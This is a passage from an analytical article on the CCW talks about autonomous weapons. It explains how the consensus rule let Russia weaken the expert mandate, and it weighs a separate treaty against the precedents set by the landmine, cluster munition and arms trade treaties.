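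The Swiss can point to one real change, which is that the experts must now produce the instrument itself. The previous mandate, which the United Nations (2025) restated, covered only elements of an instrument. The experts also start from a report that all 128 parties accepted in September. But the legal form remains open, so the conference made no progress on the question that mattered most to the seven states. Drafting will also be harder, because until the form is decided the experts will face the choice between "shall" and "should" that arose in September in almost every sentence.

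### How consensus shaped the result

Any one party can block a decision in the CCW, so the outcome depends more on how willing each state is to end the talks without an agreement than on how many states want a treaty.

Russia could accept leaving without a mandate. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The treaty's supporters feared leaving with nothing, as a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, and Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours. Russia got most of what it wanted because the supporters could not accept failure. They made repeated concessions, and Russia had little reason to make any until the text was weak enough.

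Nobody can be sure that all of these concessions were necessary. A delegation that says it has no instructions may be telling the truth, or it may be bargaining. The supporters could have left "negotiate" in the text until morning to see what Russia did, but they judged the risk too high. If the conference had collapsed, the experts would have had no mandate for 2027.

Russia's stated reason for opposing a treaty was that existing law is adequate. If so, a protocol that mostly codified that law should have been fairly harmless, and Thursday's draft came close to offering that. Russia still refused. It may have worried that a negotiated restatement would settle disputed readings of the law against it, or that codification would become a way to add new duties. Either worry is reasonable for a state that wants to keep its freedom to act, but neither amounts to believing that a treaty would be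 redundant.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, so Russia did not need its veto to avoid being bound. The veto prevented other states from making rules in the CCW's name. Such rules can affect even states that don't join, because they make a weapon harder to export or to defend in public, and allies that have joined may refuse to take part in operations that use it.

Russia objected most openly, but the United States wanted guidelines and several other governments resisted binding rules more quietly, so reports that blame Russia alone are probably too simple. A state that privately opposes a treaty can stay silent while another blocks it. If Russia had given way at 3:30, one of the others might have had to object in its place.

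The consensus rule will apply at least twice more, first to the experts' text and then to a later meeting of the CCW's parties, which must decide whether to adopt that text as a protocol. The second decision is riskier for supporters, because they could spend two years weakening the text to keep reluctant states on board and still have one of those states refuse to make it binding.

Consensus has an advantage: a rule on autonomous weapons that China, Russia and the United States accepted would reach many of the armies most likely to use them. All three joined the CCW protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, which the parties agreed in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely. But blinding lasers were a minor capability that armies could easily do without, and the CCW has not produced a new protocol since the one on explosive remnants of war in 2003.

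### A treaty outside the CCW

In den Bosch warned in March that without agreement some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty. States have done this twice when the CCW did not produce the agreement they wanted. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban, which opened for signature in December 1997. At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, the parties would not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. Norway began a separate process three months later, and participating states adopted a ban in May 2008.

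China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. Both treaties still changed behaviour, because member states destroyed their stockpiles and companies lost customers. The cluster munitions ban also strengthened its members' position inside the CCW. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed many newer cluster munitions. States that had already joined the ban had little to lose by refusing, and the proposal failed. A treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW could likewise strengthen the position of the seven states, whose main weakness in November was that they had no alternative to a CCW agreement.

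The General Assembly is another possible forum, since it decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. The treaty's supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Those supporters already had a text worth adopting, whereas the Geneva experts' report is shorter and weaker than a treaty. States would have to put back what the United States and Russia had removed. They could also add the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people, which had no realistic chance of getting through the CCW.

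Autonomous weapons differ from mines in ways that make the comparison less encouraging. By 1997 mines had injured people in dozens of countries, and doctors could show the victims to journalists. Many generals thought they could manage without mines. Autonomous weapons have fewer documented victims so far, and armies in Ukraine are adopting more autonomy to cope with jamming. A ban on mines is also easier to verify than a rule about who selected a target.

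A treaty's effect would depend heavily on which states joined. *Army of None* lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers of the Harpy, and of these only Chile signed the 42-party paper, so a treaty joined only by its strongest supporters would hardly affect that market. If France, Germany and most of NATO's European members joined, the market would lose a large group of rich buyers, and American forces would have to plan joint operations around allies who could not use certain weapons. But in November these governments asked for something less than a binding protocol, and several of their neighbours have just left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

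After the conference, the ICRC repeated its call for binding rules. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would now have to pursue such rules elsewhere. A group of states could draft its own treaty in 2027 while still attending the expert meetings in Geneva. Small delegations might struggle to do both, and governments hostile to a treaty might cite the separate process as a reason to abandon the Geneva talks. But a state thinking of blocking the 2028 text would have to consider that others might then finish a stricter one without it.
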